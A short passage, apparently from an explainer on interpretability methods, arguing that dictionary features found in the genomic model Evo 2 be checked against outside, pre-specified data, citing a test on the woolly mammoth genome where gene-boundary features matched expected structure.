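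Only outside data can expose all four artefacts, and only if the researcher decides in advance what would count as a match. Otherwise, a large dictionary compared with enough databases will produce some matches by chance. The data should also come from outside the model's training set. One test of Evo 2 used the woolly mammoth genome, which the model had never seen, and features for the boundaries within genes picked out the expected structure there.
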